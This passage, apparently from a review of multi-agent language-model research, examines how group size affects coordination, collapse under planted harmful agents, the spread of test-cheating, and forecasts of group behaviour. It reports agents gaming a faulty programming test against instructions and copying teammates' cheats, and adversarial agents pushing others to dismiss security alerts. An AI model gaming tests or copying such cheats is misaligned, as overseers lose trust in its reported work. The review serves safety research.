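Group size mattered less than the choice of model. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. The larger model's success rate rose from 59.1 to 75.4 percent when the prompt didn't mention that some agents might be malicious, although no agent was malicious in either case. These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to a fleet in late 2026. A more durable design lesson is that conventional code can always settle such a question for any number of agents, for instance by taking the number of the first agent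 on the list.

### When a few agents are harmful

If an attacker takes over some instances, a larger fleet could be safer because the attacker controls a smaller share of it, or more dangerous because harmful messages can reach more instances.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of group size in a simulated stock market, where 100 to 2,000 agents exchange messages with their contacts and trade for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents promote a stock to sell it at a higher price. The society *collapses* if their influence spreads widely and, at the same time, the price becomes badly distorted or trading largely stops.

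Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, and became common over a narrow range of harmful shares. Half of the runs collapsed when 4.7 percent of agents (about 5) were harmful in a society of 100, and when 2.2 percent (44) were harmful in a society of 2,000. The share at which half of the runs collapsed was roughly proportional to n^(−0.222), where n is the number of agents in the society, so the number of harmful agents at that point was roughly proportional to n^0.778.

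Whether a larger society is safer therefore depends on how agents become harmful. If 3 percent of agents become harmful, a society of 100 has three harmful agents and usually survives, while a society of 2,000 has 60 and usually collapses. If an attacker controls exactly ten agents, the society of 100 usually collapses and the society of 2,000 usually survives. Below the point of collapse, doubling a society's size while keeping the number of harmful agents fixed reduced the severity of disruption by about 46 percent.

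However, nearly all the agents in these societies followed hand-written rules. At most five agents used a language model in the society of 100, and at most ten in the society of 2,000. These agents made only high-level choices, such as how strongly to promote a stock, once every five days. A version without language models behaved much the same, with the collapse point falling from 4.75 percent for 100 agents to 3 percent for 1,000. Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues also found the same trend with five other language models, but changing the model could hardly have made much difference when so few agents used one. The results describe how harm spreads through this simulated market, and language-model agents might react differently to the same messages.

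The network's structure had a clear effect. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the collapse point by 1.7 percentage points. When harmful messages could reach only direct contacts, collapse never became likely at the shares tested. Making agents follow others more closely had little effect.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

All of Vaid's experiments used language models, including recent ones. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade any trick to pass it and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Making the code pass that test counted as cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone.

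Team size by itself made no difference. When agents saw an empty record of their teammates' work, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. The contents of the record did matter. In another experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

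Group size can still matter a lot, because a larger group is more likely to produce the first cheat. Suppose one agent in 1,000 cheats without having seen another agent do so, and all agents write to one shared record. A test of single agents would measure a cheating rate of 0.1 percent. After one round, the chance that the record contains a cheat is 0.7 percent with 7 agents and 23 percent with 256. If 94 percent of the agents who see an accepted cheat copy it, a given agent's chance of cheating in the next round is below 1 percent in the group of 7 and about 21 percent in the group of 256.

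This calculation assumes that every agent reads everything, as agents could on the message board in the July 2026 incident. In Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of only six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

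The planted cheater can't explain most of the cheating in that first round, because only six of the 191 agents that weren't planted, about 3 percent, were its neighbours. In another experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which is a likely reason for the other cheating. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than other agents, but some of that difference may come from problems that made cheating easier for a whole network. The experiments that changed only the contents of the record are better evidence that agents copy each other.

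Vaid didn't run networks of other sizes, so the results don't show whether cheating would have reached a larger or smaller share of 2,000 agents. Warnings from the honest agents about the faulty test kept cheating at 12 percent instead of 30. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and other kinds of cheating may spread differently.

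### Where small measurements predicted large groups

In some experiments, researchers successfully predicted the behaviour of larger groups. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents met in pairs, remembered five meetings and earned points when their choices matched, much as in the naming game. The researchers then replaced some agents with adversaries that always voted to dismiss.

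The forecast uses only records from before the attack. From these, Magistrali and Shani calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when it remembers d dismissals by its partners. If n agents include k adversaries and the honest ones dismiss with probability m, then an honest agent's partner dismisses with probability

φ = ((n − k − 1)m + k) / (n − 1).

The number of dismissals among five remembered meetings then follows a binomial distribution, which gives

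m = Σ_d C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), for d from 0 to 5.

The forecast is the value of m that solves this equation. It is a fixed point, as in the mean-field equations, because honest agents who dismiss at this rate see just enough dismissals to keep dismissing at the same rate. Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before running the attacks. They used a slightly simpler formula for φ in the groups of 12.

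| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast rate of dismissal | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The same g(d) also predicted the behaviour of groups of 24 and 48 agents to within 5 percentage points. The formula for φ suggests that this is because group size has little effect when g(d) and the share of adversaries stay the same. For example, if m is 65 percent and a quarter of the agents are adversaries, partners dismiss 74.5 percent of the time in a group of 12 and 73.9 percent in a group of 48.

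A tolerance of 5 points is generous, however, because a constant guess of 65 percent would also have passed the test in the table. The forecasts for the different sizes were usually a little too high, and they concern only the average. Magistrali and Shani separately counted runs in which at least three quarters of the honest agents favoured dismissal for three rounds in a row, and the method doesn't predict when that happens. The other model families they screened responded too uniformly to the alerts for the method to be tested on them.

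*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) predicted the behaviour of networks of 1,000 agents from measurements of a single agent. Each agent, running the small model Mistral 7B, was told how many of its contacts had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. The study measured how often the model chose to share by prompting it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. The resulting probabilities correctly predicted how far posts would spread, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network.

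The prediction worked only because it used a separate measurement for each number of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Applying the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent gave badly wrong results. Posts spread through the network from even the smallest starting number of sharers when agents were matched by the fraction of contacts that had shared, and hardly spread at all when they were matched by the number. A company therefore can't assume that a test result from a group where every instance sees all the others holds for a fleet where each instance sees six others.

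These agents had no memory, and their prompts contained only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect a decision. Such complete coverage is rarely possible with agents that do real work. When Magistrali and Shani tried to predict their groups' behaviour from a single agent with invented memories, they overestimated the rate of dismissal before the attack by 18 percentage points, so they used records of real interactions instead.

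Itkin gives a more general condition for when a simple model of the average agent can predict the behaviour of large groups. If all n agents react to the same number, such as a price or a count on a shared status page, the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a group 100 times as large has a tenth of the error. If separate communities of agents see different information, part of the error remains however large the group becomes, and the model has to represent each community. In simulations based on measured responses from language models, this pattern held for 12 of 13 response sets, with the exception coming from GPT-4o mini, the smallest model tested.

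*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a two-parameter formula for how many of n agents contribute independent evidence. A company could fit the formula to a small pilot before deciding how many agents to run, but doing so assumes that the trend in the pilot continues. In the naming game, a pilot with up to five Llama agents would have missed the preference that appeared only in groups of six or more.
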